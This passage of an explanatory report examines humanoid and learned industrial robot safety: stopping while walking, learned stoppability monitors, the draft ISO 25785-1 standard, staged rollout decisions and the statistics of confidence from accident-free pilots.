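The calculation also assumes that the hazard stays in place, but a humanoid can walk towards the person. At an assumed 0.5 metres a second, it could cover up to 0.55 metres in 1.1 seconds, which raises the distance to about 2.4 metres. Ding and colleagues limit this advance by restricting the robot's speed and the points it may walk to. The formula also does not allow for a robot that falls at the end of its stop, which can hit someone roughly its own height away.

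An integrator could move the curtain outwards, but this uses up factory floor. Another option is a solid gate that stays locked until the robot has come to rest. Workers would have to wait, but their safety would no longer depend on how quickly the robot stops.

### Stopping in mid-step

A walking robot is continually tipping forwards and catching itself with the next foot. When both feet are on the ground, it has a wide base and can slow down quickly. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually can't freeze without falling. It has to finish the step, put its foot where it can absorb the forward motion, and then come to a stand.

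A simple model shows where the foot has to land. It treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height *z*, moving at speed *v* on a leg that weighs nothing. To bring the mass to rest, the foot must land ahead of it by

*d* = *v* × √(*z* / *g*),

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For a mass 0.9 metres above the floor moving at 1 metre a second, *d* is about 0.3 metres. This is farther forward than the toes of a foot planted directly under the body, so the robot needs another step.

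The light curtain has to be far enough away to allow for the slowest of these stops. Braking harder does not necessarily shorten the stopping distance, because stopping too abruptly can topple the robot. The brakes on a bolted-down arm have a similar limit in principle, but the arm cannot fall on anyone.

### Can a network predict whether a stop will work?

Some researchers train a second network to monitor whether the robot could still stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) define safe stoppability as the probability that a fixed stopping routine would bring the robot to a stable stance without a fall, a collision or an overstretched joint. Three of these researchers also worked on the Siemens study.

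They recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They then reproduced moments from the recordings in a simulator, triggered the stopping routine at each one and labelled the outcome safe or unsafe. A network learned to predict the label from the robot's state, and the team collected extra examples where its predictions were worst. In use, the robot would stop as soon as the network's confidence fell below a threshold, while it could still stop safely.

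The unsafe outcomes were mostly collisions, not falls. The routine moves the arms into a set posture without taking the surroundings into account, so they can hit the cart while the feet stay still. An integrator could redesign the arm movement or leave more room around the cart. Because falls were the minority, the experiment provides less evidence about balance than its title suggests.

On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones, so it missed about one unsafe state in 17 and would have raised many false alarms. The safe and unsafe labels came from simulated stops, so the test does not show how often the real robot would have collided or fallen. In a separate simulated test, the monitor's accuracy on unsafe states dropped from 88.8% to 74.7% when the floor had more grip, because abrupt stops tipped the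 robot over the edges of its feet. A certifier would therefore need to know which floors the robot will walk on.

Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2. At its strictest setting, it recognised 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation, but only 62% of safe ones. However, SIL 2 requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and accuracy on a set of examples does not measure failures per hour. If the robot entered one unsafe state an hour, a monitor that missed 0.6% of them would miss one about every 160 hours. The accuracy figure also excludes failures of the computer and sensors. The later Siemens study concludes more cautiously that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

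*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) also covers cases where a standing stop is unlikely to work. One network estimates the chance of a successful stop, and another estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop on its feet only if both estimates have been favourable for five consecutive readings, or a tenth of a second. Otherwise its joints switch to damping, which resists movement as the robot goes down.

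In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of nearly 180,000 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. It succeeded much less often at speeds of 2 to 3 metres a second. This supports a speed limit, which is easier to certify than a neural network.

The decision rule makes the robot fall more often. In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have ended in failure if the robot had always tried to remain standing. The rule wrongly approved only 31 of these, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. With the rule, the robot would therefore go down about 2,290 times, nearly three times as often. Nearly all of these would be damped falls, so the rule improves safety only if a damped fall is much less dangerous to people nearby than an undamped one. Long and colleagues describe their damping method as intentionally simple and expect others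 to replace it.

They also ran 150 trials on a real G1, 30 for each of five motions. The stop failed in 5 of 90 trials of the three easiest motions and in 28 of 30 trials of the hardest. The team had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred these failures from the networks' own outputs. The failures on easy motions matter most for factories, because simulation had suggested that such stops would almost always succeed.

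### ISO 25785-1

Existing standards do not cover an industrial robot that has to balance. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the existing standard for driverless trucks excludes such machines, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard does not apply in industry.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. According to ISO's page on the draft, it covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels or arms. The definition doesn't depend on whether a robot counts as a humanoid, so a four-legged inspection robot or a machine balancing on two wheels can be in scope, while a humanoid torso on a base that stays upright without power is not.

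The draft applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access. It does not cover robots that people wear, ride or steer entirely by remote control, or hazards such as explosive atmospheres and molten metal. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2, on integrating the robot into an application, will follow, so integrators of balancing robots may still lack a dedicated standard after Part 1 appears.

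The project received formal approval in May 2025. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation told ZDNet Korea that by February 2026 more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and had met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul. She gave a target of about May 2028 and called the 36-month schedule fast for a standard. The text has reached the committee draft stage, in which national bodies comment on it. It was still under review in September 2026, and ISO's member countries must still vote on it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*.

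According to the German standards body DIN, a European version has been in preparation since January 2026. If the EU lists it, robots that meet it will gain the presumption of conformity that robot arms already get under ISO 10218.

Manufacturers are building humanoids without waiting for the standard. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* reports that China made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and that an official expected the full-year total to exceed 100,000. Most of these are probably not doing factory work. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* finds real industrial use at only a few named sites. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's Optimus robots were not in material use in its factories.

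### Barriers, wheels and controlled collapse

Agility Robotics, the American company that makes the humanoid Digit, explains in *Built for the Real World* that its third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but a communication fault could make the robot fall. They later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also works if communication is lost.

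Agility says this was still not enough to guarantee people's safety, so every Digit it has deployed works behind barriers. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interviewee from the company describes the barriers as about waist high. They keep people out, but a robot as tall as a person could topple over one, so the integrator has to keep either the robot or the nearest walkway well back. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* reports that Digit passed a field inspection by an OSHA-recognised laboratory at a customer's site in November 2025. The robot was working in a segregated area at the time, so the result is not evidence that it can work safely among people.

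Other makers try to remove the danger of falling. Dexmate puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the weight low. "It will not fall," its co-founder told the Wall Street Journal in the report that Mint republished. If that holds even when the robot reaches for a high shelf with a heavy load, engineers can cut the power and use the ordinary safety methods for mobile machines. But a wheeled robot can't climb stairs or step over obstacles.

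Neura Robotics keeps the legs on its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1. Its founder says that a robot with a failed knee joint will first try to recover its balance and, if it cannot, will collapse onto itself like an imploding building. This should reduce the area in which someone could be hit. A certifier would need to know whether the collapse still works without power or after the main computer has crashed, because if it fails in either case, the fail-passive gap remains.

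Makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. That was before OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) recorded a serious injury at a museum. In the known laboratory incidents, no robot fell on anyone. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements. In OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), a larger Unitree robot thrashed while hanging from a crane, brought the crane down and narrowly missed technicians. Cutting the power would have been the right response there, because a suspended robot does not fall when it loses power. The best way to stop a humanoid therefore depends on its situation, which the safety system must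 be able to determine reliably.

### Working without a barrier

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and says it will work near people without barriers. The company has a commercial reason for removing them. Its chief business officer said that a warehouse cannot put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that Boston Dynamics and 1X are also taking large advance orders for humanoids meant to work alongside people.

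Digit 5 stands 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kg. Its sensors and AI software scan for people, and it can walk around them, stop or sit down. A separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone comes too close, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility has also added a hand-held stop control and sensing from outside the robot.

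Sitting down is the most interesting response because a robot that is stable when seated can then switch off its motors without falling, which leaves it in a fail-passive state. It still needs a working controller to sit down, and the separation distance would have to allow for the time that takes. A fault halfway through could still cause a fall.

External sensors can provide a second way to detect people, but they cannot help the robot keep its balance. Digit 5 may therefore depend on learned software both to detect a person and to stop safely. In the EU, a notified body might have to assess the learned detector under the Machinery Regulation, which will apply before Digit 5 goes on general sale.

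The company's chief technology officer told TecnoAndroid that the safety case was still unfinished. The robot is expected to carry a CE mark but did not have one at its unveiling. NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's computer for detecting people, has an accredited laboratory for inspecting robotic AI systems. That accreditation covers the laboratory's competence and impartiality and does not certify Digit.

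The timetable has slipped as well. In March 2026, Agility said it was on track to deliver a humanoid that could work safely near people that year. In August, eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported that customers were due to receive early units in December. Agility now plans early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year.

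DigRobots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to Claims Journal. Because those robots worked behind barriers, the hours provide little evidence of how well Digit 5 will detect a person in an aisle. Records from those hours could show how often a Digit falls and what its controller was doing at the time. A certifier would need those records broken down by robot and software version, since Digit 5 has new legs.

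## How are rollout stages defined, and who decides to move to the next?

Removing Digit's barriers widens its rollout by changing who can come near the robot. A developer can also widen a rollout by moving the robot to a new place, giving it a new task or adding more machines. In a sound plan, each of these four changes is a separate decision.

### Four ways to widen a rollout

In the castings cell, a new location may mean different lighting and a walkway closer to the fence. A new task, such as picking oily castings, changes the images the network receives and how well the gripper holds. Admitting more people changes who might get hurt and how predictably they behave. Adding machines barely changes the risk from each one but makes incidents more frequent. If one cell throws a casting once every ten years on average, ten cells will average one a year. The cells may also share a flaw that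 appears in all of them on the same day.

Widening two of these at once makes it hard to tell which change caused an incident. Suppose the first cell jams eight times a week. The factory opens a second cell under different lamps, sends it the first oily castings, and counts 30 jams in a week. The cause could be the oil, the lamps, or glare that appears only when both are present. Retraining the network on oily castings would not help if the lamps are the cause. If the factory had tried oily castings in the first cell and dry ones in the second, it would know what each change does alone. If a problem then appeared only when it made both changes together, the combination would probably be the cause.

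Some changes can't be separated. Removing a fence usually means fitting new sensors and slowing the arm, so the developer should treat the result as a new system rather than the old one with a wider domain.

### Six stages for a learned robot

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends raising realism, exposure and physical consequences gradually, and advancing only when evidence shows that the safety claim will still hold at the next stage. It sets no thresholds. The table applies this approach to the castings cell, using invented criteria based on the cell's safety case.

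| Stage | Evidence that opens the next gate | Event that sends the system back |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The network meets its jam limit on varied bins, and a sample of real grasps matches the simulator's predictions | Real grasps fail in a way the simulator never produced |
| Test cell | At most four jams in 20,000 grasps, and the arm stops safely after every deliberately introduced fault | A fault that the arm doesn't detect |
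| Running without control | On live pictures, the network chooses only castings, within the permitted space and in time | It chooses a glove, a tool or the side of the bin |
| Supervised operation | Twelve weeks with no more than 20 jams in any week, and no stop by the technician that prevented harm | The technician has to prevent harm, or the arm makes a move nobody can explain |
| Unsupervised operation behind guards | A new safety case for shared space, with the people detector checked against the light curtain | More than 20 jams in a week, or an unapproved type of casting in the bin |
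| Shared space | No further gate | The detector misses a person, or a contact exceeds the force limits |

This particular arm should probably never reach the last stage, because heavy castings make force limits impractical.

The variety of simulated grasps matters more than their number. A million grasps of clean castings in good light add little. The survey recommends measuring coverage by the conditions that affect capability and risk.

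When the network runs without controlling the robot, it receives live pictures and records what it would do while a worker or an older program does the picking. This exposes the network to real dirt and shift changes at almost no risk. The method works well for a people detector, which the factory can check against the light curtain, but less well for grasping. If the network would have picked a different casting from the one the worker took, nobody learns whether its grasp would have jammed, and the next picture shows the bin as the worker left it.

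Supervised operation tests the robot and the technician together, so a clean record may be partly due to the technician. The factory should count every intervention as a failure unless a replay of the recorded data shows that the arm would have stopped safely on its own.

A gate based only on completed tasks would count a trial as a success even if the robot moved unsafely. The survey instead proposes a "safe-success rate", the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose the arm places 980 castings in 1,000 trials but swings too fast near the opening in 30 of those 980 trials. Its completion rate is 98%, but its safe-success rate is 95%. The 30 fast swings are more worrying than the 20 castings it left in the bin.

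How far to send a system back depends on which assumption failed. A worn gripper needs a repair and a short retest, but a grasp that the simulator could not have predicted also casts doubt on the simulation results. The survey also lists reasons to downgrade a robot that has had no accident, including expired evidence and unavailable monitoring. Moving a system back should be easier than advancing it. Advancing needs a recorded decision, but any worker should be able to stop the arm without phoning a manager, as operators at the Yokkaichi plant did.

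### Who opens the gate?

During factory commissioning, the integrator and the employer normally decide when to move to the next stage. The main gate is validation under ISO 10218-2, which concerns the safety functions more than how well a network grasps objects. An employer that wants a supervised period or a limit on jams has to put it in the purchase contract or its own procedures, even though it loses money every week the cell isn't producing.

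For driverless trucks in Western Australia, the mining company decides, but it has to explain its plan to a regulator. A working group of mine operators, manufacturers and officials developed the relevant code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). The code describes automation as a commercial decision, but the company must still submit a project management plan that covers commissioning, system changes, training, the ramp-up and the investigation of failures. Adding driverless machines to an existing mine counts as a substantial change and calls for an addendum.

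The code advises companies to "start simple and small" and to keep driverless machines apart from crewed ones where possible. Companies should commission the system in a suitable area, such as a segregated one, and make each test result traceable to the system version tested. The target is safety at least as good as a conventional mine could reasonably achieve, even if communications fail. The code does not specify how many hours or kilometres would demonstrate this, so the company proposes the evidence and the regulator judges it.

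The legal basis changed on 31 March 2022, when new safety laws that also cover mining took effect, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *New Western Australia work health and safety (WHS) laws commence*. The new regulations require an operator to have a safety management system before mining begins, as Mining Magazine's *WA launches code of practice for mine safety* (2022) reports. WorkSafe WA still publishes the code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, which still refers to plan approval under the 1994 act. The code is therefore a better guide to staging a rollout than to current paperwork requirements.

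Other mining regulators are less involved. *Regulatory considerations for automation* (Burns, 2022) describes one that does not approve autonomous equipment or require notice of it, but will prohibit its use if workers may face serious risk.

**Driverless vehicles in California.** The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides when a manufacturer can move to the next stage, through a series of permits. Rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, and rules for driverless testing and public use followed in April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). Under the latest rules, which date from 28 April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies for commercial deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle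 Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table gives the minimum distance in autonomous mode on public roads.

| Vehicle | Miles with a driver before driverless testing | Driverless miles before deployment | Miles before widening an existing permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Other light vehicle | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
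| Heavy truck | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

A large company could meet the distance requirement quickly, since 50 cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in ten days. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the miles to be driven throughout the intended operating domain, and the application must include collisions, hard braking and system failures from the past year. No fixed number of failures disqualifies an applicant.

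For deployment, the manufacturer also describes its safety case, which the DMV may discuss with outside experts. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows approval only if testing satisfies the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". California therefore sets the minimum exposure in advance but leaves approval to the department's judgement, much as Western Australia does.

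California's rules are more precise about reversing a rollout than about advancing one. The DMV can reduce the number of vehicles, the area or the hours of operation, or require a driver back in the seat. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, and it lifts them once the manufacturer has shown how it corrected the problem. The DMV can therefore reverse the step that caused the problem without ending the programme.

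### How companies judge their own evidence

Before a regulator sees an application, engineers inside the company have already decided that the system is ready. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) examines how they decide, using interviews with nine automated-driving practitioners from nine companies in six countries. The researchers found seven of them through existing contacts and two by approaching companies. Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes and followed a list of open questions. The researchers then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes, without choosing categories beforehand.

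The interviews revealed no universal threshold for moving to the next stage. One interviewee compared results with requirements set before testing began. Another described staggered releases with mileage targets, during which the company also checks that the vehicles keep behaving as expected. Two relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear how much was enough. An interviewee whose company structures its evidence as a safety case still found it hard to define "safe enough" in the argument's top-level claim, and nobody reported a generally effective way to do so.

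Song and colleagues interviewed only nine people, most of whom they knew, so the sample can't represent an industry. They also did not inspect any test records, and the interviewees might have described their companies' decisions as more orderly than they were. Still, large vehicle makers lack an agreed threshold even though they have far more test data than most developers of factory robots, so integrators probably won't have a published number of hours to rely on soon.

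Two interviewees said that time and resources affect how much testing teams do, and the study reports that tight schedules can force teams to accept known limitations. In the castings cell, the pressure to cut a twelve-week stage short would come in about week nine, when a customer is waiting and nothing has gone wrong. The best defence is to write down the pass mark and who may waive it before the stage starts. A manager can still end the stage early, but has to sign a waiver rather than quietly reinterpret the results.

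### When an update resets the evidence

A stage tests one version of the software. If a factory retrains its grasping network every month and a stage lasts three months, no version completes a stage. Freezing the software would solve this but would leave known faults uncorrected for weeks.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change. A minor change may need only targeted tests, while a change to the robot's core behaviour may require re-evaluating the whole system. A better average score does not by itself justify releasing an update, because the new version may do worse on a rare but dangerous case.

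For the castings cell, the fence tests and stopping times still apply after retraining, provided that the limits on speed and reach stay the same, but the measured jam rate does not. The factory could repeat the 20,000-grasp test, which takes 40 hours, and then install the new version in one of its ten cells. The other nine provide a comparison with the same lamps and castings. If the updated cell jams more often, the factory can restore the old version with little loss. Updating all ten overnight would remove the comparison and expose every cell to any new fault.

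In California, a manufacturer needs new approval to deploy vehicles on other types of road, in new areas, at other hours, at speeds more than 15 miles an hour higher, in conditions the permit excluded, with another vehicle model or at another level of automation. The California DMV does not include software updates or fleet size in this list, so a company can replace the driving software on a deployed fleet without a new application, as long as the vehicle's declared functions and limits stay the same. The manufacturer validates the update itself. Requiring approval for every version would delay urgent corrections, but under the present rule, the miles used to support a permit may have been driven with software the cars no longer use. Tying each test to a software version, as Western Australia does, would at least show when this has happened.

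### Independent gatekeepers and the cost of delay

The case for an independent gatekeeper is that the people who know a system best usually gain from its release. But independence alone did not prevent the loss of the Nimrod, and the delay caused by a review can prolong existing harm. If workers lift castings by hand at ten stations and each station causes one back injury every five years, delaying automation by six months leads to about one more injury.

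Estimates of the losses from delay are poor for real systems. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) models how computing limits, safety testing and approvals delay driverless vehicles. In the model, a car that can drive anywhere is delayed by up to several decades, while vehicles for fenced industrial sites arrive much sooner. Perrone runs a company that makes autonomous vehicle technology. The results also depend heavily on assumptions. In one example, raising the assumed rate of improvement from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the required test distance from about 10²¹ miles to 4 × 10¹², a factor of about 250 million. Such a model can illustrate that delays add up, but a regulator cannot use it to judge whether a particular six-month review is worthwhile.

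A sensible compromise is to choose who approves each move to the next stage according to the harm a wrong decision could cause. While a fence and a light curtain contain the arm, a mistaken approval mostly wastes castings and time, so a safety engineer who doesn't answer to the production manager can approve the move quickly. If the fence is removed, a wrong decision could kill someone before anyone can reverse it. An outside assessor is most valuable for that decision, and a few months' delay is easier to justify.

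## How much confidence does an accident-free pilot give?

The person who approves the next stage often relies mainly on a pilot in which the robot hurt nobody. The supervised stage in the castings cell lasts twelve weeks, or 960 hours of operation. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the factory can conclude with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than once in about 320 hours. Performance level d requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To conclude that the rate is lower, the factory needs either far more hours of operation or good reasons, established before the pilot, to expect the robot to be safe.

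### The rule of three

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at an average rate of λ an hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is exp(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. After *T* hours without a dangerous failure, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Showing that failures occur less than once in a million hours takes about three million failure-free hours. That is about 340 years for one robot running around the clock, or 750 years for the castings cell at 4,000 hours a year. A hundred identical cells would need seven and a half years, and the factory would probably change the software many times before then.

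*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" here means a robot with a failure rate above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It does not mean that the robot is 95% likely to be safe. The paper compares its own method with a widely cited RAND study, which used this kind of calculation for driverless cars. By the RAND calculation, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers.

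The rule depends on several assumptions:

- the failure rate stays constant, so nobody changes the software or the task;
- one failure does not make another more or less likely;
- the pilot contains the same mix of conditions as later operation;
- someone notices every failure.

A single failure during the pilot raises the requirement from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million.

For a people detector, encounters are a better measure than hours. Showing that it misses fewer than one person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. The castings cell has 1,000 entries a year, so collecting that many there would take 30 years. A test team that sends a dummy through the opening once a minute could finish in about 500 hours. But the result would apply to real workers only if the dummies varied as much as workers do in posture, clothing and speed.

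### Using what engineers already know

The rule of three leaves out what engineers knew before the pilot, such as how thoroughly they had tested the software. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge. An assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (together, these probabilities are called the "prior") and then revises the probabilities as evidence comes in.

The prior is hard to choose because nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors often pick a mathematically convenient curve instead. With many observed failures, the choice would hardly matter, but after a pilot with none, the result may depend heavily on the curve.

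Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this because the assessor has to state only part of a prior belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this detector fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours." Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim after the pilot, and the assessor reports that level of confidence.

Suppose the assessor wants to be 95% sure that the detector fails less than once in a million hours. In the worst case, a good detector fails exactly once in ten million hours and a bad one just over once in a million, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. The odds that the detector is good start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. After *T* clean hours they are

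9 × exp(9 × 10⁻⁷ × *T*) to 1,

so the assessor needs about 830,000 hours, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. An assessor who started with only 10% confidence would need 5.7 million.

The method can therefore require more or less operation than the rule of three, depending on how good the earlier evidence is. However long the detector runs, this assessor can't claim that it fails less often than once in ten million hours, because nothing in the original statement supports a better figure.

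An accident-free pilot can more easily support less demanding claims. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles for restricted industrial or farm sites, where a company might only need to show less than one failure in 1,000 miles. With 90% prior confidence that the failure rate is ten times lower than that, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough.

### Confidence bootstrapping

A factory manager may need to know only whether the robots will get through the next year without hurting anyone, rather than the failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, show how to answer that question. They also show how each period of safe operation can justify a longer or larger one, which they call confidence bootstrapping.

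They divide operation into "demands", such as trips or encounters with people, and assume that each has the same unknown probability *Q* of ending in a mishap. After *n* demands without one, the probability of getting through another *m* is

*R* = E[(1 − *Q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / E[(1 − *Q*)ⁿ],

where E is the average over the assessor's prior beliefs about *Q*. The assessor states only *P*, the prior probability that the system has no design fault capable of causing a mishap, in which case *Q* is zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give an explicit worst case for this kind of problem. If the future operation is *k* times as long as the past, it can be written as

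*R* = [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *x*],

where *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the pilot without a mishap. The assessor uses the value of *x* that makes *R* smallest.

If *P* is 92% and *k* is 5, the worst value of *x* is about 0.69. A fault that causes mishaps more often would probably have caused one during the pilot, while a fault that causes them less often would be less likely to cause one later. The clean pilot reduces the probability of a fault from 8% to 5.7%. If the fault exists, it has an 84% chance of causing a mishap in the next period, which is five times as long as the pilot. The risk of a mishap in that period is therefore 0.057 × 0.84, or about 4.8%, which leaves just over 95% confidence that there will be none.

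The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which the probability of no mishap stays at or above the required level. Here it is five times the past operation. The table shows how much prior confidence other horizons require, according to Bishop and colleagues.

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap | For a 99% chance |
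|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who thinks a fault is as likely as not can still justify a short extension of the pilot. But to predict accident-free operation for a hundred times as long as the pilot, the assessor needs almost as much confidence before the pilot as afterwards, because the pilot adds almost none. Aviation is an extreme case. In the online discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a participant who published a 1993 paper on very high reliability recalls that flying an aircraft before certification adds almost no support to a claim of less than one accident in a billion hours.

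### A growing fleet on a restricted site

Bishop and colleagues apply the method to a hypothetical fleet that does simple, well-understood work in a protected place, such as driverless trucks in a mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, a total of 120 vehicle-months. With 92% prior confidence, the horizon is 600 vehicle-months, or ten years of operation for five vehicles.

From month 24, however, ten more vehicles start work every month. *t* months later, the fleet will have run for about another 5*t* + 5*t*² vehicle-months, which reaches 600 when *t* is a little over 10. The horizon in calendar time therefore drops from ten years to about 10 months, even though nothing has gone wrong and no vehicle has become more dangerous.

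The horizon lengthens again as the larger fleet accumulates safe operation. If the fleet grows linearly and the pilot's operating time becomes negligible in comparison, the horizon approaches √6 − 1 (about 1.45) times the time since growth began.

A slower start reduces the drop. If three vehicles join each month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. By the formula, the lowest point comes about halfway through the first year, when the horizon already includes some of the faster growth planned for later. The company gains about five months of margin but has 84 fewer vehicles at the end of the year.

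The same arithmetic applies to the castings cell. If one cell runs for twelve weeks and the 92% figure is justified, the horizon is 60 cell-weeks. Ten cells would use that up in six weeks. Starting with three cells instead would give the factory 20 weeks to look for problems.

Koopman warns in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that large fleets keep running into situations that small ones rarely meet. If one vehicle meets a situation every 50 years on average, a pilot of ten vehicle-years has about an 82% chance of never meeting it. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would meet it about 20 times a year.

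### Can anyone justify 92%?

The 92% is an input to the calculation and has to come from design analysis and testing before the pilot. Bishop and colleagues consider such confidence plausible where a simple safety monitor protects the vehicle, for example by braking when a laser sensor detects an obstacle ahead. They don't think it is generally plausible for complex control functions that rely on machine learning. The stop logic in the castings cell is simple, like the safety monitor.

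An assessor can replace "no fault" with "a mishap rate below a very low limit". In one example, the assessor is 80% confident that a driverless car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10% risk of an accident during testing. Accident-free operation then justifies three times as much further operation. The company could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If there are no accidents, these 13 vehicle-months justify another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, this threefold rule is a good approximation for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months. After that, the risk of an accident at the permitted rate is no longer negligible.

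A learned people detector would be hard to qualify even on these terms. If it misses one person in 1,000, a good result for a common classification task, it will miss about one worker a year in the castings cell. The developer would need strong evidence that the detector is far better than that before letting anyone rely on it.

Engineers have also been badly wrong about software they had checked at great expense. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

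### Failures and incomplete records

If a mishap occurs, the basic bootstrapping model gives no confidence in future operation. The system evidently has a fault, and the assessor has said nothing about how bad a faulty system could be. To recover any confidence, the assessor needs other evidence from before the pilot, such as evidence that even a faulty version would probably fail very rarely.

Developers may prefer to correct the fault and start counting again from zero. This discards the failure along with the earlier successes, and it assumes that the correction worked. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that keeping the whole record and assuming that the correction changed nothing is more cautious.

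In one example, an assessor wants 99% confidence that software will handle the next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor initially treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the software must handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If it fails once, the required total rises to 9,229. A developer who restarts the count after a failure on demand 1,000 would finish after 5,602 demands in total. Under a conservative prior that only partly matches these starting beliefs, the required totals are 46,861 demands without a failure and 52,320 with one.

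The record also has to distinguish between kinds of failure. In their 2026 work on operational data, Salako and Muhammad find that omitting this information makes no difference while a monitor has no failures, but can matter greatly after one. In one scenario, a monitor fails once after roughly 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows only that it failed would calculate that about a thousandth as many are enough. Knowing the kind of failure leads to a more cautious answer because the assessor had thought that kind almost impossible. No factory monitor will make this many decisions, but the ratio shows that a failure count alone can be very misleading.

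Failures may also come in clusters. A camera might work well all summer and miss people repeatedly when the winter sun is low. Salako and Muhammad calculate that if an assessor has some doubt about whether failures are independent, the worst-case confidence first rises and then falls, eventually towards zero, as the clean record grows. This is because conditions can stay favourable for a long time, so even an unreliable monitor may produce a long clean record. The remedy is to run the pilot in varied conditions, since a longer run in the same ones may not help.

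Unnoticed failures are easier to allow for. If workers report only half of all dangerous failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a record with none reported is twice as high, and the required three million hours become six million. The factory would have to estimate the share of failures that goes unreported.

### Moving to a different setting

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the pilot. When a developer moves a robot, counting all the earlier hours would be too generous, but discarding them would waste evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works out how to give those hours partial credit.

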